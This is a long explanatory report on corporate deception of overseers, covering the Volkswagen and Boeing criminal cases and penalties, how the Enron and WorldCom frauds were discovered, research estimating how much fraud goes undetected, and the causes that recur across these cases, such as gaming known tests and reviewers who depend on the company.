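Prosecutors can also end a deferred prosecution agreement early. They ended at least four ahead of schedule after the government paused enforcement of the law against foreign bribery in February 2025, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. That year the Justice Department's Fraud Section indicted three companies, its first such indictments in 15 years. However, Tonolli, a lawyer who reviewed the section's work, reports that it imposed no monitor in any settlement. Without a monitor, prosecutors rely more on the company's own account of whether it has reformed.

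## How were Volkswagen and Boeing punished?

Both companies admitted in writing that they had deceived a federal agency. Volkswagen pleaded guilty and was convicted. Boeing made its admission in a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors later decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, but it still avoided a conviction.

### How prosecutors arrived at Volkswagen's fine

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty* (2017), Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in Detroit in March 2017: conspiracy to defraud the government and its customers and to violate the Clean Air Act, obstruction of justice for destroying documents, and importing the cars using false statements.

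The company's plea agreement with the Department of Justice sets out how prosecutors calculated the fine. They followed the federal Sentencing Guidelines, formulas that American judges must consider but need not obey. They started with the financial loss the crime had caused and halved it because either side might have lost at trial. The resulting base fine was $8.54 billion, which implies that they estimated the full loss at about $17.1 billion.

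They then gave Volkswagen a culpability score. Every company starts with five points. Volkswagen got another five because the offence took place in a very large unit and someone senior there had taken part in it, condoned it or deliberately ignored it. Obstruction added three, and cooperation took away two. The total was 11, and a score of 10 or more multiplies the base fine by between two and four.

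| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base fine (half the estimated loss) | $8.54 billion |
| Range after multiplying by two to four | $17.1 billion to $34.2 billion |
| Bottom of the range, less about 20% for cooperation | About $13.8 billion |
| Less a credit for civil settlements | $11 billion |
| Criminal fine | $2.8 billion |

The two points for cooperation made no difference, because a score of 13 would have led to the same multipliers. The separate discount of about 20% was worth some $3.3 billion.

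The credit mattered much more. It represented the money Volkswagen had already agreed to pay car owners and to put into a trust that would fund reductions in NOx pollution. Such a credit is sensible because a company that expects one has less reason to fight its customers in court. But compensation mostly repairs damage, and if a company that cheated only had to repair the damage when caught, it might reasonably gamble on not being caught.

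The multiplier is supposed to prevent that by making the fine larger than the loss. It failed here because prosecutors halved their estimate of the loss before doubling it. The bottom of the range therefore equaled their original estimate, and the discount then took the total below it. Volkswagen agreed not to contest this calculation but did not endorse it.

Volkswagen also paid $1.5 billion to settle claims for civil penalties. With the criminal fine, the total was $4.3 billion, or about $7,350 for each of the 585,000 cars, compared with the $64 per engine that the truck-engine makers paid in 1998.

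Volkswagen also accepted three years of probation and an independent monitor for up to three years. In return, prosecutors promised not to charge the company or its subsidiaries again over the diesel cars, but this did not protect individuals. By the time of the agreement, Volkswagen had dismissed six people, suspended eight and disciplined three more, a total of 17, although about 40 employees had deleted documents.

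After its conviction, Volkswagen kept selling cars in the United States and remained one of the world's largest carmakers. Unlike Arthur Andersen, it needed no waiver to stay in business. Its monitor, Larry Thompson, who had defended the decision to charge Andersen when he was deputy attorney general, finished his work in 2020.

### Boeing's 2021 agreement

Prosecutors charged Boeing in January 2021 with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States and filed a deferred prosecution agreement the same day. Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion. NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe* breaks this down into $1.77 billion for airlines that had bought the 737 MAX, $500 million for the families of the 346 people who died, and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total.

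Boeing's fine of $243.6 million equaled what prosecutors thought it had saved by avoiding simulator training. Federal law caps this kind of fine at twice the gain or twice the loss from the crime, whichever is greater. Prosecutors used the loss for Volkswagen but the gain for Boeing, which put Boeing's maximum at $487.2 million. If they had used Boeing's loss and counted only the $1.77 billion in compensation for the airlines, the maximum would have been more than $3.5 billion.

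That would have been harder to prove, because prosecutors would have needed to show that lying to the FAA, and not just a bad design, had caused the loss. But they might have succeeded. In October 2022 Reed O'Connor, the federal judge in Texas hearing the case, ruled that Boeing's conspiracy had directly harmed people who died in the crashes, although he did not have to apply the standard of proof that a jury would.

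The agreement did not require a monitor, so for three years prosecutors would have to rely largely on Boeing to reform itself. PubKGroup, a publisher on government contracting, reports that prosecutors saw no need for a monitor because they blamed the concealment on specific individuals.

### The breach and the rejected plea

The agreement was due to expire on 7 January 2024. Two days earlier, the door plug blew out of the Alaska Airlines aircraft. In May, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's public record of the case, *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Prosecutors did not allege that the missing bolts were themselves a fraud.

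In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay the maximum fine of $487.2 million, serve probation and have an independent monitor. The U.S. Department of Justice asked the judge to deduct the $243.6 million that Boeing had already paid.

O'Connor rejected the deal in December, mainly because of how Boeing's monitor would be chosen. He objected that Boeing could veto the government's choice. Fortune (2025) reported that he was also concerned that diversity policies at Boeing and in the government could make race a factor. The families had opposed the plea as too lenient and welcomed its rejection, but without the plea they did not get the conviction they wanted.

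### Why did the judge dismiss a charge he thought should go ahead?

On 29 May 2025, after a change of administration, prosecutors signed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) with Boeing and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. News reports valued the deal at $1.1 billion, but only $243.6 million was a new penalty. Another $444.5 million was for the victims' families. Boeing had to spend the remaining $455 million on its own compliance, quality and safety programmes, and spending since July 2024 counted towards that amount.

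The fine and the investment were the same as in the rejected plea deal, but Boeing avoided the conviction, the probation and the monitor. Instead of a monitor, Boeing would choose and hire a compliance consultant, who would report to prosecutors and recommend improvements.

When the agreement ends after two years, Boeing's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that the company has reported any evidence of fraud against regulators or airlines. The chief executive and the head of compliance must also certify that the company has met its compliance obligations. A knowingly false certification would be a federal crime. Prosecutors will therefore depend partly on Boeing's own certification that it has stopped deceiving people.

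Prosecutors gave three main reasons for the deal. They said Boeing had made meaningful progress on compliance, partly under closer FAA supervision, and that the deal would benefit the families and the public immediately. They also said a trial might end in acquittal, as it had for Mark Forkner, the technical pilot whose messages were central to the case.

The families were divided. Prosecutors said the relatives of 110 victims supported settling before trial or did not oppose the agreement, according to Fortune (2025). Others asked O'Connor to refuse the dismissal and appoint a special prosecutor. They argued that Boeing was paying to avoid a conviction, that the fine was below the maximum, that no independent party would check the company, and that it would be too late to revive the charge if Boeing broke its promises again.

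O'Connor granted the dismissal on 6 November 2025 but rejected much of the reasoning behind it. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he called the claim that a trial was too risky "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the crime. Boeing also could not easily dispute the breach, since it had agreed in 2021 to let prosecutors alone decide whether one had occurred.

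O'Connor also noted that prosecutors had argued in 2024 that Boeing could not fix its culture without an independent monitor, but a year later trusted it to do so with a consultant it had picked. He concluded that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public".

Judge O'Connor was probably right about the risk of acquittal, but Forkner's case was relevant. A company can commit a crime only through its people, and the conspiracy charge against Boeing rested on two employees who had misled the FAA. A jury had already acquitted one of them, Forkner. O'Connor answered that Forkner's main defence had been that he was a scapegoat for wider failures at Boeing, which would hardly help Boeing. Boeing's signed confession would also have been very hard to explain away.

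None of this gave him the power to refuse the dismissal. Under the precedents that bind his court, a judge must presume that prosecutors are acting in good faith. The judge may refuse a dismissal only if they clearly have an improper motive, such as a bribe or a personal dislike of the victim, and not because he disagrees with them about the public interest.

### The families' appeal

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled against the families in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* on 31 March 2026. O'Connor had already found that prosecutors violated the families' rights as crime victims by negotiating the 2021 agreement without consulting them. But the appeal judges held that this challenge no longer mattered, because the agreement stopped binding anyone once Boeing broke it.

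The judges rejected the challenge to the 2025 agreement because prosecutors had discussed it with the families on a video call beforehand. They also disagreed that it was too late to revive the charge, which was still pending when Boeing signed. They ruled that the law on victims' rights did not let them consider whether the dismissal served the public interest. The court refused a rehearing in May.

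Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, points out in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had told the families in December 2023 that their challenge was premature. Five months later, Boeing's own breach made the challenge too late. Cassell is not neutral, but he describes the sequence correctly.

Compensation has been easier to obtain. According to *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026), a law firm with 93 clients connected to the crashes announced on 1 September 2026 that payments from the new fund were starting. Each victim's estate gets an equal share, nearly $1.3 million. The two funds total $944.5 million.

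Civil juries can award much more. In August 2026, a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of an Irish-born United Nations employee who died in the Ethiopian crash (CP24, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family*, 2026). Naoise Connolly Ryan, the widow whose name is on the failed appeal, heard Boeing accept full responsibility for that crash in open court, according to Finn's *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). Boeing did not admit a crime by accepting civil responsibility.

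### Who went to prison?

The first two people sentenced to prison in the Volkswagen case had worked for its American subsidiary, and both had pleaded guilty. In August 2017 a federal judge sentenced James Liang, an engineer whose title there was "Leader of Diesel Competence", to 40 months and a $200,000 fine. In December, Oliver Schmidt, who had run the Michigan office that filed the applications, received seven years and a $400,000 fine.

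Neither man had been in charge of engine development when Volkswagen chose the software. American prosecutors could bring them to court because Liang lived in California and Schmidt had come to Florida on holiday. They charged more senior managers too, but most of them were in Germany, which does not normally extradite its citizens to the United States.

German courts took longer. In May 2025, almost 19 years after junior engineers first objected to the software, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. It sentenced the former head of diesel development to four and a half years in prison and a former head of engine electronics to two years and seven months, and gave the other two suspended sentences. The defendants could still appeal.

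The most senior executives have received lighter punishment. Rupert Stadler, Audi's former chief executive, pleaded guilty in Munich in 2023 to fraud for letting sales of rigged cars continue after the scandal broke, and received a suspended sentence and a fine of €1.1 million. Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive until 2015, agreed in 2021 to pay the company €11.2 million over its claim that he had neglected his duties. His criminal trial opened in September 2024 but stopped within weeks after he had an accident at home. The court had reached no verdict on him when it convicted the other four.

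No one at Boeing went to prison. A Texas jury acquitted Forkner, the only person prosecutors charged, in March 2022. Dennis Muilenburg, the former chief executive, paid $1 million that year to settle SEC charges that he had misled investors about MCAS after the crashes. He neither admitted nor denied the charges. Prosecutors did not charge the managers who approved the 2016 redesign or the authorised representatives who kept their doubts within the company.

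For many of these people that was probably the right result. A criminal fraud case needs someone who knew the truth and meant to deceive, and at Boeing the knowledge was spread across many people. The law could do little about a false impression that many people had created in good faith, or at least without proof of bad faith.

By contrast, the former chief executives of Enron and WorldCom went to prison. Jeffrey Skilling of Enron was sentenced to 24 years, which a judge later reduced to 14, and Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom to 25. Andrew Fastow, who ran Enron's partnerships, received six years, and Scott Sullivan, WorldCom's finance chief, received five. A jury also convicted Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, but he died before sentencing. David Duncan, who led Andersen's audit of Enron, pleaded guilty but withdrew his plea after the Supreme Court overturned the firm's conviction, and he served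 no time.

Fastow and Sullivan, the finance chiefs, helped prosecutors build their cases against the chief executives, Skilling and Ebbers. Both pleaded guilty and testified against their former bosses in exchange for much shorter terms. Unlike Winterkorn, Skilling and Ebbers were also within reach of American courts. Their frauds took place before Congress required chief executives to certify accounts personally, but juries convicted them anyway because witnesses could describe what the two men had known.

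## How were the false reports discovered, and how many are missed?

Prosecutors can punish a false report only after someone has found it. In the cases so far, discovery took about two to nine years, and routine official checks seldom helped.

| Case | Began | Became public | How it came out | Did the routine official check help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck engines | Around 1990 | 1998 | The EPA examined an engine that had failed a test | Yes, by prompting a closer look |
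| Volkswagen | 2006 | 2015 | A university measured exhaust on the road | No, though the threat to withhold certificates helped force a confession |
| 737 MAX | 2016 | 2018–2019 | Two aircraft crashed | No |
| Enron | 1997 | 2001 | Falling share prices forced Enron to report losses | No |
| WorldCom | 1999 | 2002 | Internal auditors searched the ledger | Andersen's audits did not, but its successor helped |

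### Enron: the doubters outside

Some of the earliest public doubts about Enron came from people who had access only to its published filings. In 2000, Jonathan Weil wrote in the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal about how Enron and other energy traders counted their profits. When they signed a long-term contract, they estimated what it would earn over its whole life and reported that profit at once.

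A friend mentioned the article to James Chanos, an investor who specialised in short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Chanos told a U.S. House of Representatives committee in February 2002 that he then read Enron's 1999 annual report. Even with its generous accounting, Enron earned only 7% before tax on its capital, which he thought cost it about 9%. He read the footnotes about deals with partnerships run by an Enron executive "over and over again" and could not tell how they affected the company. Senior executives were also selling their Enron shares. His firm began short selling Enron's shares in November 2000, a year before Enron corrected its accounts.

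Chanos told this story after events had proved him right, but he had risked money on his view at the time, using documents any analyst could read. In early 2001 he invited several Wall Street analysts to discuss Enron. Many conceded they had no way to analyse it either, and he believed the fees Enron paid their firms kept them recommending the shares. But he had found poor returns and unreadable disclosures, not the fraud itself. He could not have learned from the public filings, for example, about the cash pledged to Barclays in the Chewco deal.

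### Enron: the warning inside

Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president and former Andersen auditor, knew much more. In June 2001 she began working for Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, on a list of assets that Enron might sell. The Raptors had supposedly protected some of these assets against losses. When she asked how, colleagues explained that Enron's own shares backed the protection. She testified under oath to a U.S. House of Representatives subcommittee that this was common knowledge and that people told her about it "with no concern in their voice".

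She did not confront Fastow or Jeffrey Skilling, the chief executive, because she expected to lose her job. When Skilling resigned on 14 August, she wrote anonymously to Kenneth Lay, the chairman, warning that "we will implode in a wave of accounting scandals" (quoted in Fox News, 2015). On 22 August she met Lay for half an hour. She told him that the Raptors owed Enron more than $700 million and that he should find out who would bear that loss.

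Lay promised to investigate. Watkins had asked Enron not to use its law firm, Vinson & Elkins, which had approved many of the deals. Enron used the firm anyway, hired no independent accountant and told the lawyers not to second-guess the accounting. The lawyers reported on 15 October that the problem was essentially cosmetic, and Enron announced the losses the next day. Fastow had meanwhile tried to have Watkins fired and to seize her computer.

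Her warning therefore did not expose Enron. The Raptors failed because share prices fell. The public learned of her memos only in January 2002, when congressional investigators found them after Enron had gone bankrupt.

Andersen's approval had also made the problem harder for Enron's employees to see. When Watkins took her concerns to one of Enron's lawyers, he asked how she could be right, since Andersen and Vinson & Elkins would not risk their firms by giving wrong advice. "They have blessed these structures," he said. An employee who sees something odd in the accounts may reasonably assume that the auditor understands it better.

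In October 2002 the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee criticised the whole system of oversight, blaming analysts, credit-rating agencies and auditors as well as the SEC (CBS News, *Wall Street Watchdogs Get An 'F'*). Senator Joe Lieberman said that "virtually no one" in the system had seen the disaster coming (Senate Governmental Affairs Committee, *Report Reveals "Systemic and Catastrophic Failure" of Financial Oversight in Enron Case*).

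### WorldCom: the internal auditors

WorldCom's internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, nearly found the fraud in 2001 while reviewing capital spending, the category in which WorldCom was hiding its line costs. In December they received a chart that attributed $2.3 billion, about a third of the company's capital spending over nine months, to "Corporate", compared with $2.9 billion for the group that ran the entire telephone network. An audit manager asked what projects the corporate figure covered, but Beresford and colleagues, who investigated for WorldCom's board, could not establish what answer he received. The final audit report put the corporate figure at only $174 million, with a footnote listing line costs among the items excluded.

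The auditors did not pursue it partly because they saw the financial statements as Andersen's job and did not want to duplicate its work. They also reported partly to Scott Sullivan, the finance chief who was directing the fraud. Accountants who had begun refusing to make the false entries told Beresford and colleagues that this reporting line left them nowhere to complain.

The SEC sent WorldCom an inquiry letter that March, and Bernard Ebbers resigned as chief executive in April. KPMG replaced Andersen as outside auditor on 16 May, according to the SEC. Late that month, Cooper brought forward a follow-up audit of capital spending. Employees gave different explanations for her timing. One possibility is that Sullivan had made her suspicious by screaming at her over a different audit.

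On 29 May a manager told her team that part of a gap in the spending figures came from "prepaid capacity", a term they had apparently never heard. Prepaid capacity came to about $800 million a quarter. David Myers, who ran WorldCom's accounting, suggested that the team's time would be better spent on other work. Sullivan asked them to wait until the third quarter, because management planned to "clean up" some items in a restructuring. If the team had waited, WorldCom might have written off the false assets along with genuine losses, and outsiders might never have noticed.

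They carried on, and Gene Morse, one of Cooper's managers, got access to the computerised journal system and quickly found an entry that stood out as a very large round number. On 17 June Cooper and a colleague went from office to office asking for the documents behind it. One accountant said she had made an entry without knowing what it was for and referred them to her superiors. Myers admitted that he had no support for the entries and said he would not create any.

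Cooper had already told Max Bobbitt, a director, and Farrell Malone, the KPMG partner in charge of the new audit. Both encouraged her to continue. Sullivan defended the accounting to the board's audit committee. Some directors without accounting training found him persuasive, but Malone did not. On 24 June Andersen agreed that the treatment was wrong and withdrew its opinion on the 2001 accounts. WorldCom disclosed the fraud the next day, less than four weeks after the auditors first heard the term "prepaid capacity".

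Andersen said that its work had met professional standards and that WorldCom had withheld important information, according to Accounting Today's *WorldCom Fraud may be Largest in History*. WorldCom had indeed denied Andersen access to the ledger. But a new outside auditor, which had no earlier opinion on these accounts to defend, did help.

### How many frauds stay hidden?

WorldCom was one of many companies that had to replace Andersen as their auditor in 2002. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used this forced change to estimate how much misconduct normally goes undetected. New auditors, journalists, short sellers and the companies' own directors all became suspicious of Andersen's former clients at the same time. If they found more old misconduct at these companies than investigators found elsewhere, the difference would show how much is usually missed.

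The study compared 353 companies that Andersen had audited in 2001 with 2,404 that it had not, all with assets of more than $750 million. It counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so companies could not have changed their behaviour in response to the extra scrutiny.

The method works only if misconduct was equally common at Andersen's former clients and at other companies, and if the extra scrutiny of the former clients exposed all of theirs. The normal detection rate is then the share of other companies caught divided by the share of former Andersen clients caught.

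Auditors exposed 21 cases of securities fraud, 7 at former Andersen clients (1.98% of those companies) and 14 at other companies (0.58%). If 1.98% is the true rate for both groups, ordinary scrutiny caught 29% of the cases (0.58 ÷ 1.98). The study also used three other measures. The counts below are calculated from its published totals and ratios.

| Type of case | Former Andersen clients (of 353) | Other companies (of 2,404) | Implied detection rate |
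|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud exposed by an auditor | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Accounts corrected for more than clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Securities-fraud lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues trust the first two measures most, because new auditors were well placed to find those problems. Pooling the two measures gives a detection rate of 33% (95% confidence interval: 24% to 45%).

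In an average year between 1998 and early 2005, 3.39% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later led to a lawsuit. Dividing that figure by 0.332, the estimated share of frauds that come out, suggests that about 10% of large companies were committing securities fraud, with an interval of 7% to 14%. The same calculation for companies that later corrected their accounts suggests that 41% of large companies were misreporting in an average year, though many of those errors may have been minor.

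"Fraud" here means alleged fraud. The companies settled the lawsuits, so no court decided whether anyone had meant to deceive.

### How reliable is the estimate?

The comparison assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies to begin with. Dyck and colleagues tested this on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no significant sign that they were. Andersen's clients corrected their accounts slightly more often, at 16.4% against 13.7% for other auditors' clients, but this could be chance. If the difference was real, the estimated detection rate for corrected accounts would rise from 34% to about 40%. Dyck and colleagues also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, and the two groups no longer differed significantly.

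The small number of cases is a more serious weakness. Excluding communications and transport companies raises the detection rate for auditor-exposed fraud from 29% to 59%. It barely changes the rate for corrected accounts, so that rate is the better evidence.

The second assumption is almost certainly false, because even intense scrutiny misses some fraud. About a quarter of the clients that changed firms kept the same audit partner, who had moved with them. Any fraud that stayed hidden at these companies would make the true detection rate lower than 33%, which is why the study describes its estimate of hidden fraud as a minimum. But a nervous new auditor might have demanded corrections that another would have considered unnecessary, which would have the opposite effect.

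The 10% figure also comes from applying a detection rate for accounting problems to lawsuits of all kinds, including some over hidden price-fixing. Using the detection rate for the lawsuits themselves, 47%, lowers the figure to 7%. Other methods give higher figures. In one survey the study cites, finance chiefs suggested that 18% of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent performance. Most accounting fraud probably went undetected in those years, but the exact share is much less certain. The study does not establish whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has since improved matters.

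### What did regulators find when they changed the emissions test?

Volkswagen's exposure led to a similar experiment with cars, because the EPA then began the screening that later caught Cummins. The wider investigation also led to cases against two other large manufacturers.

In January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose at least eight auxiliary emission control devices (AECDs) in about 104,000 diesel Jeeps and Ram pickups. The company denied cheating and settled in 2019 without admitting liability, but its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to a criminal conspiracy in 2022. Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz, denied the allegations against it and settled in 2020 over about 250,000 diesel cars and vans.

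These cases do not give a detection rate like the one for accounting fraud, because they do not show how many models regulators had screened and cleared, or how many devices the new tests still missed. But Volkswagen, Fiat Chrysler, Daimler and Cummins all sold diesels with allegedly illegal software in the same period, and the standard certification tests had exposed none of them. Diesel makers had an unusually strong reason to cheat, so cheating may have been less common with petrol cars.

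### Which kinds of check worked?

Independent measurement worked best for emissions, because a regulator can find that a car's exhaust is dirty on the road without understanding its software. Accounts can't be measured directly in this way, and at WorldCom the decisive step was getting access to the raw records. Chanos, an outsider, became suspicious from published figures alone, but he could not prove fraud from them.

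He also told Congress that outside auditors are "archaeologists, not detectives", and that he could not think of a major American fraud that they had uncovered in ten years. That was too harsh, since auditors exposed all 21 cases in the first row of the table above. But *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) found that detection of the reported frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004 depended more on employees, journalists and industry regulators than on investors, the SEC or auditors. People were more likely to expose a fraud if they had access to information or could earn a reward.

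Access to the evidence was not enough to expose the deception. Employees at Volkswagen, Enron and WorldCom knew about it long before the public did, but most either complained to the managers responsible or kept quiet. Watkins took her evidence to the chairman, who gave it to the lawyers who had approved the deals. Cooper, who could look up the entries herself, took them to a director and an auditor who had played no part in making them.

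## Which causes recur across the cases?

Volkswagen, Boeing, Enron, WorldCom and the truck-engine makers sold different things to different customers under different rules. The table compares the five cases on seven possible causes. "Unknown" appears only for the truck-engine makers, because they settled before a trial could reveal what had happened inside the companies.

| Cause | Truck engines | Volkswagen | Boeing | Enron | WorldCom |
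|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow check that the company knew in advance | Present: the test left out steady highway speeds | Present: the EPA published its driving schedules | Partial: simulator tests left out the alarms that accompany a real sensor failure, but Boeing chose those tests itself | Partial: Enron designed entities around the 3% rule, but Chewco failed even that | Present: Andersen regularly requested a report that staff altered, and sampled only authorised projects |
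| A classification, chosen by the company, that avoided review | Disputed: the makers denied that the rules clearly prohibited their software | Partial: Volkswagen left the software off its list instead of giving it a harmless label | Present: Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim | Present: Enron treated entities that it backed as independent | Present: WorldCom recorded running costs as assets |
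| Signers who lacked key facts | Unknown | Partial: American staff filed applications for engines designed in Germany, but a later head of their office pleaded guilty | Partial: the chief engineer said he did not know of a test pilot's slow reaction, but at least four authorised representatives had handled documents recording it | Partial: Andersen said it did not know about Chewco's pledged cash, but it understood the Raptors | Partial: Andersen apparently did not know about the false assets, but the finance chief did |
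| Reviewers who depended on the company | Absent: the EPA is a government agency | Absent: the EPA's own laboratory would have missed the software too | Present: Boeing employed the authorised representatives | Present: Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000 | Present: WorldCom was the largest client of Andersen's Jackson office |
| A commercial promise or target that came before compliance | Unknown | Present: Volkswagen planned an American launch before it had a marketable engine that complied | Present: Boeing offered Southwest $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed retraining | Partial: Enron needed a good credit rating to keep trading | Present: headquarters changed the accounts when line costs missed their target |
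| Middle managers who stopped objections | Unknown | Present: a department head told engineers, in substance, not to get caught | Partial: engineers dropped the concern after discussing it, with no known order to do so | Absent: the warning reached the chairman, who let the company's lawyers dismiss it | Partial: the finance chief and the head of accounting tried to delay the internal auditors |
| Follow-up answers that were accurate but misleading | Disputed: the makers say they warned the EPA about its test, and the EPA says nobody disclosed the software | Partial: employees described the emission controls but omitted the software, and also told outright lies | Present: Boeing admitted to "half-truths, and omissions" | Disputed: an Andersen partner testified that Enron called Chewco's papers unobtainable | Absent: managers refused access and altered documents instead |

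None of the seven causes is clearly present in every case. A narrow, predictable check comes closest, followed by a classification the company chose for itself.

The table's five columns also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they amount to about three independent cases. Andersen audited both Enron and WorldCom, and Volkswagen and the truck-engine makers exploited the same kind of weakness in the same agency's tests.

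### When a company knows the test

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, studied a similar problem in England's health service, where the government punished managers who missed published targets. They define gaming as subverting a target, for example by "hitting the target and missing the point". One target required family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. In many places, patients then could not book an appointment more than 48 hours ahead.

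When an organisation reports that it has met a target, its overseers may be looking at any of four situations:

- It performs well everywhere, including where nobody measures.
- It performs well where someone measures and badly elsewhere, as the truck engines did on the highway.
- It meets the target in a way that defeats the purpose, as Volkswagen did with software that recognised a test.
- It missed the target and manipulated the figures, as WorldCom did with its line costs.

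The overseer can't tell from the report alone which of these is true. A rigged Volkswagen and a car that wasn't rigged could produce the same emissions reading in the laboratory.

Bevan and Hood also warn that gaming can spread, because honest organisations learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. That may be why the EPA found the same practice across most of the truck-engine industry. A company that kept to the cleaner timing on the highway would have sold engines that burned more fuel than its rivals'.

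The EPA's history also gives some evidence that the type of check matters. After 1998, the agency added limits on truck engines' highway emissions but kept testing cars on published schedules. The next large cases involved diesel cars and pickups, some of which the EPA supervised under its car programme. Cars and trucks also faced different limits and had different buyers, so the type of check may not fully explain this pattern.

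### Who decides what needs a closer look?

No regulator can examine everything equally closely, so someone has to separate routine items from unusual ones. The company usually does this because it knows the product.

Boeing benefited twice from having something new treated as a version of something existing. Ford School's *Boeing 737 Max*, a teaching case, notes that the FAA's process was more relaxed for existing technology and assumed that new 737s were largely the same as approved ones. Boeing then presented MCAS, a function within the new aircraft, as an extension of an existing one. At Enron and WorldCom, the way items were labelled directly changed the accounts.

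A label that is convenient for a company can also be technically accurate, as Boeing's was. A regulator could still learn something by asking what a different label would have cost the company.

### Do dependent reviewers make reports less truthful?

Dependence is not a necessary cause, because the EPA missed the truck-engine makers' and Volkswagen's software although it did not depend on those companies for its income. But dependence can do harm on its own, and the evidence for this is better than for any other cause in the table because it comes from an experiment.

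In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who reported on their pollution. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues spent two years testing a reformed system that gave auditors an incentive to report accurately (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Under the reform, auditors reported more truthfully and falsely showed far fewer plants as compliant. The factories also reduced their pollution.

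The American studies of accounting fees mostly tested whether consulting work corrupted auditors, and found little sign that it did. The Gujarat experiment concerned something more basic, the company's power to choose and pay its own auditor. American companies had that power whether or not they also bought consulting from their auditors.

Replacing the company's reviewers is harder when few other people understand the product. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, illustrates this with a test in which technicians fire birds from a cannon into a running jet engine. The FAA chose a speed of 200 knots, arguing that faster birds would put less stress on the critical part of the fan blades. The pilots' union doubted this and pointed out that airliners often fly faster at low altitude. Settling the question requires detailed knowledge of how fan blades break, and most people with that knowledge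 work for manufacturers.

Downer argues that the FAA therefore mainly judges the engineers and only indirectly the aircraft, which he calls "second-order" regulation. Through constant contact with the industry, the agency learns which engineers are competent and honest. He expected the agency to notice if important people had serious doubts about a design.

With MCAS, the FAA did not notice, perhaps partly because the delegation system had changed. The FAA selected and trained the individual designees Downer describes, usually after the manufacturer had nominated them. Under the later ODA system, it authorised Boeing's unit as a whole, and Boeing's procedures limited the unit members' direct contact with federal engineers. The FAA still relied on judging people, but it knew less about them.

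### Where did the knowledge stop?

The table gives only mixed support to the idea that false reports arise because facts are withheld from the people who sign them. In four cases, some of the people vouching for the product or accounts lacked an important fact that others who shared that responsibility knew. A personal signature therefore helps only if the signer is honest and knows the facts. WorldCom's finance chief, Scott Sullivan, knew them, but he was directing the fraud.

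Volkswagen is the only case of the three in which middle managers clearly blocked objections. The rank of the person who heard an objection seems to have mattered less than that person's interest in rejecting it. Volkswagen's department heads, Enron's lawyers and Boeing's MCAS engineers all had a stake in the work they were judging.

Commercial targets explain why these companies wanted a favourable report but little else, because nearly every company announces launch dates or sets profit goals before it has done the work. Misleading answers to follow-up questions mostly explain why a deception lasted, since a company gives them only after someone has begun asking.

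### Cheating, error and a mixture of both

Volkswagen comes closest to the popular idea of corporate crime, in which managers weigh the likely profit against the likely punishment. Its engineers knew the software's purpose before the first American sale, and in 2014 its managers kept hiding the software after being briefed on the possible fines.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this idea the "amoral calculator" model and thinks people apply it too widely. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies, which found that people had carefully weighed costs and benefits in only two. Her main example is NASA's decision to go ahead with the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, in which seven astronauts died.

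On several earlier flights, the shuttle's booster rockets had come back damaged. Each time, engineers found what looked like a local cause, fixed it and ran tests, and the next flights were usually fine. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes one such fix, an extra sealant of heat-resistant putty around the rubber O-rings. When damage appeared again, the engineers compared it with damage they had already accepted. Over several years they came to treat a serious fault as routine, which Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance.

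NASA had reviewers to challenge these judgements, but the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers relied on each team for information about its own. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", because the organisation's structure hides problems even when nobody intends to hide them. The night before the launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold weather by telephone. Managers at the booster manufacturer muted the line, overruled their engineers and came back recommending a launch. People at the other two sites did not know that the engineers still objected. Vaughan studied a large archive of NASA documents and concluded that the managers had broken no rules and that the disaster was a mistake rather than misconduct.

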